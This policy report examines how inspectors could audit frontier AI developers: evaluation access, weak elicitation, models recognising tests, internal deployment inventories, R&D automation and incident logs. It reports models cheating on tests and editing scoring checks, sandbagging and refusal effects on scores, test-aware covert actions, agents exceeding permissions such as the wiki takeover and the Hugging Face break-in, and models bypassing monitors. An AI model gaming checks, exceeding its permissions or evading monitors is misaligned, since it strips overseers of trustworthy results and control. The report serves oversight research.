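None of the three treatments is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the evaluation tests whether the model can do long research projects honestly, though a model that finds a shortcut may never try the honest route. If the evaluation tests whether the model can break into computers, extracting hidden source code is evidence of a relevant skill, which a score of zero would conceal. Dropping the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

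METR considered none of the figures robust, and its task suite is also unreliable above 16 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

The interval of 5 to 40 hours around the estimate of 11.3 hours covers only the uncertainty that remains after METR has decided how to score cheating. The estimate of 71 hours is well outside it. A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour estimate and its interval would have thought the interval covered the main uncertainty, and would have missed the cheating, which was the most alarming observation.

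METR still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development. Relying on those scores is the weakest point in the evaluation, because a model that cheats on METR's tests may cheat on OpenAI's too. In at least one of OpenAI's tests, another model checked for invalid strategies and gave cheating attempts a zero. But METR's list of what it received doesn't include transcripts of OpenAI's own tests, which an inspector would need to see whether the supplied scores were sound.

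OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises METR's evaluation fairly and links to it, but gives none of the three figures. OpenAI suggests that the cheating may reflect better instruction-following and training that made the model more persistent. An inspector could test that explanation by reading what the model had been told and checking whether it recognised that it was breaking a rule. According to METR, the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so rates from different testers are hard to compare. In its own cybersecurity tests, Britain's AISI found attempted cheating in 12 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, compared with 15 percent for GPT-5.5.

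### Weak elicitation

A low score may reflect weak elicitation rather than a lack of ability, which is why OpenAI's card describes its capability results as a lower bound.

Refusals often make a model's score hard to interpret. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological threats, with a warning threshold of 80 percent, based on experts' answers. GPT-5.4 scored 65 percent, below the threshold, when refusals counted as wrong, and 83.8 percent, above it, when they counted as right. Transcripts would let an inspector separate refusals from mistakes, but finding out what the model knew would require a version trained not to refuse.

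To detect weak elicitation, inspectors would need the full list of run settings, including the reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers). In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings it offers, because these cover the vast majority of use, and capability tests at the highest. Both choices are defensible. But OpenAI suspects that the model's tendency to overstep instructions in coding work comes partly from its persistence at the highest settings. A good safety score at the lowest setting is therefore weak evidence about how the model behaves in coding work at the highest settings, which OpenAI's own staff use widely.

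Developers want their models to score high on the benchmarks they advertise and low on tests of dangerous abilities. An inspector can compare the settings used for each kind of test. If a model had ten hours and the best tools for an advertised benchmark but one hour and no tools for a hacking test, the developer should have to explain why.

### Models that recognise a test

A model's evaluation results can change greatly when it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that in the joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, removing o3's remarks about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent.

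The unedited chain of thought is the obvious place to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested, but an absence of such signs is hard to interpret. When Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledges in its card that the newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or may have recognised them without writing it down.

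Anthropic has examined a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text, for signs that it recognises a test without writing that it has. It found these signs in its Mythos Preview model 6.5 percent of the time, and written recognition 0.8 percent of the time. An inspector who had only the chain of thought would have missed most of these cases. But the methods for reading activations are new and could produce false alarms, and a model that recognises a test can still misunderstand its purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the purpose of one of Apollo's tests in about 70 percent of samples.

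Better evidence comes from running the same test twice, once normally and once with the model's internal signs of recognising that it is being tested suppressed. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour when those signs were suppressed. An inspector should ask for both sets of results, or for the means to produce the second set herself.

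She could also compare the tests with what OpenAI calls deployment simulation, in which the new model writes the last turn of real past conversations. OpenAI found that models almost never reasoned about grading in these simulations. If a model behaves worse in the simulation than in formal tests, a plausible cause is that it recognizes the tests. The simulation is imperfect. For coding work, another model has to imitate the computer system, and when OpenAI asked a model to pick the real record from each pair, it chose the simulated one 42 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Ordinary conversations also rarely contain the extreme situations that testers worry about most.

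### Tests and thresholds that change

Developers have good reasons to change a test after seeing results, since old tests become too easy for newer models and staff find errors in them. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its time horizons in March 2026. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaces machine-learning problems that had become too easy, merges two categories of forbidden content, and warns that its severity ratings for misbehaviour in coding aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

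Such changes make it harder to hold a developer to its earlier statements. OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.5 would misbehave in use, but then changed its simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare the forecast with the actual rate.

Readers of the card also can't tell whether OpenAI set the threshold for one new biology test before or after seeing the scores. The test measures how well a model predicts which variants of a virus shell will package successfully. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600, which OpenAI describes as preliminary and based on expert guidance. Nothing in the card suggests that OpenAI chose the threshold to fit these scores. But because the threshold is preliminary, OpenAI could raise it without breaking any promise if the next model scores 0.61.

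An inspector needs a dated history of each test and threshold, showing who approved every change and which results that person had already seen. She should also ask staff to run the old and new versions of a changed test on at least one model, so she can tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

### Two scales of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels and match each to one of the code's standards, though they accept that others may interpret the code differently.

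| | AL1, "best practice" | AL2, "state of the art" | AL3, "more innovative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Queries, chain of thought, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, safety filters on or off | Adds further training on the evaluator's data, and the probabilities of output words | Adds activations, other internals and full access to the filters |
| The company's own test results | Assertions about the results | Detailed descriptions of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
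| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues think developers could clearly provide AL2 access today. The access developers give has sometimes fallen below even AL1; for example, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most a week to test it.

The row on test results seems too cautious for inspectors. They would get transcripts of the company's own tests only at AL3, alongside experimental work on model internals, although reading transcripts requires no new technology. The concern is that the transcripts may reveal hazardous biology or weaknesses in safeguards. A company could address this by having the inspector read them on the company's computers, and Charnock and colleagues don't require the same access level in every row.

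Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, called AI Assurance Levels, which cover more than tests of a model.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What auditors could find | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, chain of thought, company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
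| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs, interviews, repeats of some internal tests | Sloppy practice and favourable selection of results | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Internals of all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
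| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They guess, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the upper levels.

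METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly at the bottom of both scales. AAL-2 is the most useful step up for checking test results, because auditors at that level repeat some of the company's tests and can catch a developer that reports only favourable results. An embedded inspector's standing right to look at anything is closer to AAL-3, but that level also depends on reliable accounting for all computing power, which isn't ready. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, and an inspector could adopt that rule immediately.

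### Internals and versions without safeguards

The main argument for access to a model's internals is that questioning it reveals only how it responds to those questions. Its activations might still contain signs of an unwanted goal that training has only hidden. A tester who sees only the model's answers may also need tens of thousands of tries to see a dangerous answer that it rarely gives. If she can see the output probability of each word, she can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly, though not of every other way of phrasing it.

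Testing a model without its safeguards shows what a user could do with it if the safeguards failed. A tester who has only the normal product can't easily tell whether the model is unable to explain how to make a weapon or whether its safeguards are blocking the answer.

For both, Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo would benefit from this rule, and the evidence for it is incomplete. As of January 2026, methods that use full access to a model's internals had proved most useful on openly available models, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried them on a closed one. The rule still seems sensible for inspectors, who otherwise couldn't check results that the company obtained by those methods.

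Developers limit access mostly for security reasons. Output probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and deeper access might let them reconstruct some of its weights. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company normally offers models intended to be public or production-ready, and gives deeper access, under strict security, when an evaluation requires it.

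These are good reasons to control how an inspector gets access, for example by keeping the model on the company's servers, but weaker reasons to refuse access altogether, since the company's own staff already use these versions.

Developers also have limited staff and computing power. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It asked outside assessors to review the methods and results rather than repeat the work, because few organisations outside the big developers had the necessary infrastructure. The assessors' advice led to changes in the final procedure, but reviewers who can't repeat any of the work have to trust that the company ran it as described. An inspector could choose one part of such an experiment and watch the company's staff repeat it, which would take much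 less staff time and computing power than repeating the whole experiment.

OpenAI's sample contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require its written approval before assessors publish. METR understood the review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report to be about confidentiality and did not change its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A developer can reasonably want to keep trade secrets out of a published report, but that doesn't justify withholding a test result from an inspector who is legally bound to secrecy. She shouldn't need the company's approval to share the result with her agency.

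## Models used only inside the company

Developers often start using a model before they finish testing it, and some models are never released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned in autumn 2026 of three unreleased models at Anthropic. One had finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. Staff were already using the most capable one for research. An inspector whose access began at release would not have known about any of them.

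### What counts as internal deployment

Internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model, is hard to separate from testing because testing a model also involves using it. A rule that treated every test as a deployment would cover thousands of checkpoints. A more practical rule would count a model as internally deployed if the company relies on its output for anything other than judging that model, or if the model can act on systems outside an isolated test environment.

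Engineers might connect a new checkpoint to their programming tools for an afternoon to see whether it beats the current model, and keep some of the code it writes. This is a deployment, because the code stays in the company's systems. It would be a test if they discarded the code and the model could reach nothing outside the test environment. A rule that applied only after a week's use would not cover such a deployment, even though a thousand copies running for four hours do 4,000 hours of work, about two years' worth for one person.

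A model that writes training code clearly counts as used inside the company. Its code, and any training data it generates, shape the next model and stay in use after the company switches off the model that produced them. A model that scores another model's answers during training also counts, though few engineers would describe this as using it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model with unwanted goals could exploit these roles, for example by planting those goals in training data. This is speculative, but ordinary mistakes in generated code or data can persist in the same way. An inspector therefore needs to know about retired models as well as current ones.

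A loan to a partner is harder to classify. If a developer lends an unreleased model to a cybersecurity firm for two months, this isn't strictly internal deployment, because the users aren't the developer's own staff. The developer could also argue that a loan to one firm isn't a release. It should list the loan anyway, because otherwise neither the rules for internal deployment nor those for releases would cover the model. The inspector could read the developer's records of the loan, but would need a term in the loan agreement to see what the firm did with the model.

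This definition easily covers a model that the company will never release, but most current rules can't. The June executive order's framework and the AI Kill Switch Act both depend on someone outside the company getting the model. Before that happens, the model may already have been used for months to help build its successor. Clymer and colleagues observed in 2025 that the American and British testing institutes assessed models only before external release and had no mechanism for tracking those in internal use. Some statutes now require reports on internal use, but an official who receives one may still not know which models are running today.

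Clymer and colleagues also worry about unauthorized deployments, in which an AI agent takes computing power meant for experiments and uses it for its own work. Such a deployment would not appear on any approval form, so an inspector should first list what is running on the machines and then compare that list with the company's approvals.

### The inventory and how to check it

She would ask for five things, and could compare each with records that the company's systems produce automatically.

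| What the inspector asks for | How she could check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models in use, on loan or retired | Records of which weights are loaded on which chips, and total chip hours | Models on rented computers that the company left out of its accounts |
| Who and what may use each model | Access lists, compared with logs of requests | Several people sharing one account |
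| Permissions of each model | Settings of the systems it can reach, and a supervised attempt at a harmless action that the list forbids | Permissions that change after the check |
| Share of activity that software monitors or people review | Transcripts sent for monitoring or review, divided by all transcripts produced | Whether the reviewers read carefully |
| Share of research that models carry out | A sample of tasks, traced to transcripts and the history of the code | Honest disagreement about who led a task |

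The company should be able to produce the inventory easily, because running a model requires specifying which weights to load. Names are a less reliable way to identify models, since engineers may keep the same name when they replace the model behind it. The inspector can ask for a fingerprint of each file of weights, which is a short number calculated from the file's contents. If the fingerprint changes, the model has changed, even if its name is the same.

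Access lists have to include software as well as people, because an automated testing system may call a model far more often than any researcher does. A model's permissions matter at least as much as which model it is. One copy might answer questions about the staff handbook while another edits training code, starts jobs on 5,000 chips and opens web pages. So the inspector needs a separate line in the inventory for each combination of model, users and permissions.

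Anthropic has published some figures on monitoring and review, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). One system checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August 2026 it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. Another system checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. People review the 50 or so with the highest priority.

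These figures are useful, but their denominators are very different. An inspector who heard only that "all high-priority cases get human review" might assume that people review far more than 50 transcripts a week. She should ask for the counts behind every percentage and for a sample of both blocked and permitted actions. In February and March 2026, METR piloted outside assessments of the risks from AI systems that four companies used internally.

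### How much of the research do models do?

The last item in the inventory, how much of its research a company has automated, is the hardest to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, warns that scores on capability benchmarks may not reflect it. The paper proposes measures that companies, outside organisations and governments could track. Anthropic agrees about benchmarks in *When AI builds itself* and argues that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

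Anthropic's own measure is the R&D Automation Index, one of three sets of figures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude led under 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. It did none of the work entirely alone, but at least collaborated on more than 90 percent.

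凤凰网 describes how Anthropic built the index:

1. It drew about 15,000 tasks in model development from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of which are at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

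Anthropic's own models did the rating, which is an obvious weakness. They may overestimate what a model contributed, especially if the records contain its long account of the work and only a few words from the researcher who had the idea. An inspector could check this with fairly little work by picking 200 tasks at random, tracing each to its transcripts and code, and having people rate them without seeing Claude's ratings. If the true share is 26 percent, the result should fall within about 6 points of it 95 percent of the time. A sample this size would expose a large bias, for example if the true share were 15 percent, but not a small one.

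The index can also jump when the work has changed only a little. Suppose a model did nearly all of a task in February, but a researcher always had to step in once. If the next model doesn't need that help, the whole task moves into the 26 percent. The index also depends on which tasks are chosen. If Anthropic applied July's list to February, the February figure measured how far Claude could lead the kinds of work staff were doing in July, some of which may have been rare five months earlier. The inspector should ask for the full distribution across levels in both months and the weight of each category.

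ARI's fictional company reports the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of automated outputs that a person reviews. Measuring computing power can give a very different answer from counting tasks. If people lead nine small tasks and a model leads one huge experiment that uses 60 percent of the chips, AI leads 10 percent of the work by number of tasks and 60 percent by computing power. ARI also has the resident examiners file their own estimate each quarter, so that a large gap between the two filings shows that something is wrong. This is a good idea as long as the examiners work from the original logs, because if they start from the company's summary, the two estimates will agree even when both are wrong.

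OpenAI has published a milestone instead of a share. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. An inspector would want to know how many tasks staff tried, who chose them and what people did each time they intervened. A milestone also provides no new information once a company has passed it, and OpenAI's next one, an AI researcher, isn't due until March 2028.

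### From faster staff to faster progress

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated in October that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

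Even an accurate answer would be hard to use. If programming takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and becomes 12 times faster, while the rest of the job stays the same, the whole job becomes only about 1.6 times faster (1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 12)). The company's progress also depends on chips and ideas.

Experts disagree widely about this last step. Anthropic once estimated that its models would have to help staff roughly ten times as much as they did to double overall progress. That implies staff would need to be about 40 times as productive as they are without the models. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that about 5 times would be enough. If employees really are 12 times as productive, Anthropic is far short of doubling on the first estimate and well past it on the second. An inspector can't settle this from records,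 but she can insist that the company state how large a productivity gain it assumes would double progress, and show how its conclusion changes under a different assumption.

Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. An inspector could at least test the assumption about the value of a line by sampling old and new code to see how much of each staff later rewrote or deleted.

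### What METR found in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best figures so far. METR spent 11 weeks on the work and had access to staff, internal data on training and computing power, and scores for unreleased models. It compared how fast an index of many benchmark scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR's best estimate is that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, though the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3.

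METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. If progress became twice as fast and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. The index may also exaggerate the change, because it covers tasks that are easy to score and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

METR's factor of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that the company hasn't released. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but the additional models make it harder to dismiss the acceleration as one lucky release. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could still see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

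Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. The company plans to have stronger protection against theft and more thorough monitoring of its AI development in place by then (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In August its public risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

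After reading the private version, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's two versions don't contradict each other, but an official who received only the public one would have had much less reason to ask whether the stronger protections were ready.

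On November 9th, the company's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the model probably hadn't met the threshold. On November 10th, a filing for its stock market listing stated that the company had met it, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole. An inspector should therefore ask whether a threshold applies to a model or to the company. If it applies only to individual models, a developer can double its rate of progress by using several models together without any one of them meeting the threshold.

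Anthropic also removed from the published assessment most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. As with test results, that is a reason not to publish the details, but it is not a reason to withhold them from an inspector.

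### Notice before internal use

A government could require developers to announce a model before they start using it internally. In ARI's story, the company gives 45 days' notice through its resident examiners. Federal testers then have 30 days with a version that lacks the usual safeguards, and can get more time only by giving a written reason. The company can go ahead if they find nothing, but in the story they find that the model is better at hacking than the company's own tests had shown. The company has seven days to submit a plan, and it postpones internal use while it repeats its tests and adds safeguards.

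Early notice of an internal model gives inspectors time to examine its permissions before anyone relies on its work. If they learn about the model a month later, code it wrote may already be spread through the systems that train its successor, and removing that code would be slow and expensive. Clymer and colleagues add that governments need time to prepare for new dangers, such as models that can help with weapons or cyberattacks, and could lose that time if capabilities improve quickly inside a company.

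The main objection is that notice would slow ordinary research, and Anthropic's recent pace suggests that the delay would be serious. Its three unreleased models finished training over roughly three months, about six weeks apart. If a 45-day wait began when training ended, staff would get each model at about the time its successor was ready. The company could give notice 15 days before training ended, but the testers would still need their 30 days with the finished model. Researchers could not use it during that month, even for work on safety.

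ARI answers that a fixed timetable protects companies from an indefinite hold. A timetable helps them plan, but they still lose the month. For those who want AI development to slow down, a better answer is that some delay would be welcome. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slower pace. But a rule that delays only some developers may mainly help the others, and a general slowdown is a much larger policy than giving inspectors time to look.

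The rule would also need to define what counts as a new model. Developers adjust their models constantly, and it would be unreasonable to require 45 days' notice before staff could try any checkpoint for an afternoon. Staff would also have a strong incentive to label such use as testing. But if small updates need no notice, a company can make a large change in many small steps.

Much of this difficulty comes from combining notice and waiting into one requirement. An automatic entry in the inventory when a model starts running takes researchers almost no time, and it can cover even the afternoon checkpoint. A few days' notice would be enough before a model gets a powerful new permission, such as changing training code or using the open internet. The government could reserve the 30-day test for models that score well above anything already in use. It would compare each model with the last one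 it tested, so that a series of small improvements would eventually trigger a new test. Inspectors would then probably see most deployments only as they began, which is later than ARI wants but much earlier than release.

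## Incident and near-miss records

An inspector needs the company's log of incidents and near misses to learn what has gone wrong with the models in use, because a list of the models doesn't include this. She also needs to know which events staff record in the log.

An incident is an event that ends in harm or a breach, and a near miss is one in which a safeguard or luck prevents that outcome. A breach occurs when a model or person crosses a boundary set by a system's owner. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an incident or near miss, such as a test environment with an open route to the internet. A hazard can exist for months before anything happens.

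### Three events to classify

Suppose an agent in a sealed test environment tries to download a program and the firewall blocks the connection. This is a near miss, because without the firewall the agent would have connected to something outside the environment. Many installation scripts contact the internet by default, so the agent may not have been trying to escape. That makes the event less serious, but the company should still log it, because the same script would get out through any gap in the firewall.

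A cheated test is harder to classify. Suppose a model edits the checks that score its work, which are in a file it has permission to change. The model has crossed no boundary, but the editable file was a hazard even before the model changed it. If staff discard the score, no harm follows and the event is a near miss. If they rely on the false score and release a dangerous model, the event becomes an incident, so the company may have to reclassify it months later.

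A monitor might raise a false alarm by flagging an agent for reading a file of passwords that an engineer had told it to read. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action isn't enough to show that a model is misaligned, or pursuing something its developer didn't intend. Researchers who have looked into alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. The company should still keep the alert and the reason for dismissing it, since the dismissal may have been a mistake, as it was when JPMorgan's risk manager dismissed the projected loss.

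Even careful organisations use these labels loosely. METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems as near misses. The first was a near miss, because attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. In the second, attackers stole a key and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit for running AI models, so it was a small incident. An inspector should therefore classify events from the facts and treat the company's label as an opinion.

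A narrow definition can also keep an event from public view. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but didn't disclose it, and later said the takeover wasn't a security incident, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the event also doesn't clearly fit any category in the European code's reporting rules. Under the definitions used here, it was an incident because the agents wrote to someone else's site without permission.

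### What an entry must contain

The table shows what an inspector would need to know about the blocked download.

| Part of the entry | Example | What an inspector can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Attempt at 02:14, alert at 02:44, first read by a person at 09:30 | How long the agent could have continued unnoticed |
| Model version and permissions | Fingerprint of the weights, no network access allowed | Whether the same model is running elsewhere with wider permissions |
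| Transcript | The whole task, with the unedited chain of thought | Whether the agent looked for a way out or ran a routine script |
| Safeguard that acted | The firewall | Which safeguards had already failed, and how many were left |
| People told | A security engineer at 09:30, her manager at 14:00 | Whether the warning reached somebody who could stop the work |
| What staff changed | Removed the script from 12 environments | Whether they dealt with the cause |
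| Volume of activity | 40,000 tasks that week with the same permissions | How common such events are |

The half-hour delay before the alert is realistic. OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic but reviews it roughly 30 minutes later, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). The article describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, who also found that developers' public documents don't name anyone responsible for pausing or restricting a model. Someone inside may well have that job, so the entry should name that person and record when they learned of the event.

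Companies often leave out the volume of activity when they report incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI found 27 instances in which an unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue its work. That count would be alarming in 1,000 tasks but might be a curiosity in 100 million.

That case was one of six that OpenAI published on 16 September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can now flag a case, and investigators decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need slightly more work within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI set no timetable for complex cases, which probably include the most serious ones. The framework is still an improvement, since OpenAI admits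 that its earlier disclosures were ad hoc.

Published cases are only a small selection of incidents. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most weren't public and weren't known to have caused tangible harm. Many may be cheated tests or blocked attempts, but outsiders can't check. An inspector would need access to the whole log, including flags that investigators rejected, and would have to sample it as she samples transcripts.

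### What banks record and report

Banks have kept a narrower kind of log for about two decades. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, expects them to collect ten years of data on operational losses, which result from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The committee sorts these losses into seven types, such as internal fraud and system failures. For each loss above a threshold, normally €20,000, the bank records the amount, any money recovered, the cause, and the dates when the event happened, when the bank discovered it and when the loss entered the accounts.

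The gap between the first two dates is a simple measure of how well the bank detects its own failures, and AI developers could adopt it immediately. Checking that the records are complete would be harder for them. A bank that loses €50,000 has to account for the money, so an examiner can compare the loss database with the accounts. A near miss at an AI developer costs nothing and doesn't appear in the accounts, so the inspector has to compare the log with transcripts, monitoring alerts and network records, which are much larger and messier than accounts. Bank loss data also largely exclude near misses, because each record starts with a loss, although many banks collect near misses for their own use.

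Banks have a separate duty to notify their regulators of computer-security incidents. A 2021 rule from the three main federal banking agencies requires a bank to do this as soon as possible, and within 36 hours of determining that an incident has materially disrupted its business or is reasonably likely to. A telephone call or an email is enough. The rule doesn't require an analysis of the cause, so the bank has no reason to wait for one.

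An AI law could sensibly copy this short warning, but the bank rule has two limits. It covers only events that have harmed a computer system or its data, which leaves out most near misses, and the 36 hours begin only when the bank decides that the event qualifies. OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, so a similar clock would have started after the break-in was over. An inspector who can see alerts as they arrive doesn't have to wait for the company to decide.

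### When the count rises

A log can grow because models misbehave more or because the company catches more of their misbehavior. The expected number of entries is the volume of activity, times the rate of events, times the share of events the company detects.

Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks in the first quarter, with four events per million tasks, and the monitor detects half of the events. The log gets 20 entries. In the second quarter the agents carry out 20 million tasks with the same event rate, and a better monitor detects three quarters of the events. The log now gets 60 entries, three times as many, though the models are no more likely to misbehave on any given task.

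To find this out, an inspector would first divide the number of detected events by the number of tasks, which gives two per million in the first quarter and three per million in the second. She would then run the new monitor on a random sample of first-quarter transcripts. If it also finds about three events per million tasks there, the rate rose because detection improved. A reliable answer requires a sample of several million tasks, so software has to do the searching, and the company has to keep its old transcripts.

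The outside world still faces more danger in the second quarter, because 80 events happened instead of 40. A company shouldn't use a steady rate to dismiss a growing total, especially if a single event could cause serious harm.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that changes in users, tasks and settings make models hard to compare, and that monitors may miss misbehaviour. OpenAI's deployment simulations partly solve the comparison problem by having every model continue the same past conversations. Researchers outside the companies can also measure rates of misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real transcripts from a public dataset, partly to see whether misbehaviour increases or decreases over time. An inspector could use a public rate as a rough check on a company's figures, but the company's own agents often have far more powerful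 permissions than an ordinary user's agents.

A falling incident count needs the same scrutiny. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that staff may gradually remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything real, and that a monitor built for one model may apply the wrong standard to the next model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes the question of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. If it does, the log would contain fewer incidents even though the danger remained.

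Comparing companies by their counts can be even more misleading. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference mostly reflects what each company chose to publish in enough detail, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's models behave seven times as badly. METR also found that no agent in the catalogue had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that did so would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld more severe cases.

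### Estimating what the log leaves out

An inspector can estimate how many events nobody noticed by using capture-recapture. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked.

Suppose a company's log holds 40 attempts by agents to reach forbidden internet addresses in one month. The inspector searches a random part of the cloud provider's network records and finds 25 attempts, 10 of which are also in the log. The log therefore caught 10 of her 25, or 40 percent. If it caught the same share of all attempts, there were 40 ÷ 0.4, or 100. The general formula is:

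total events = (events in the log × events in the sample) ÷ events in both = 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100

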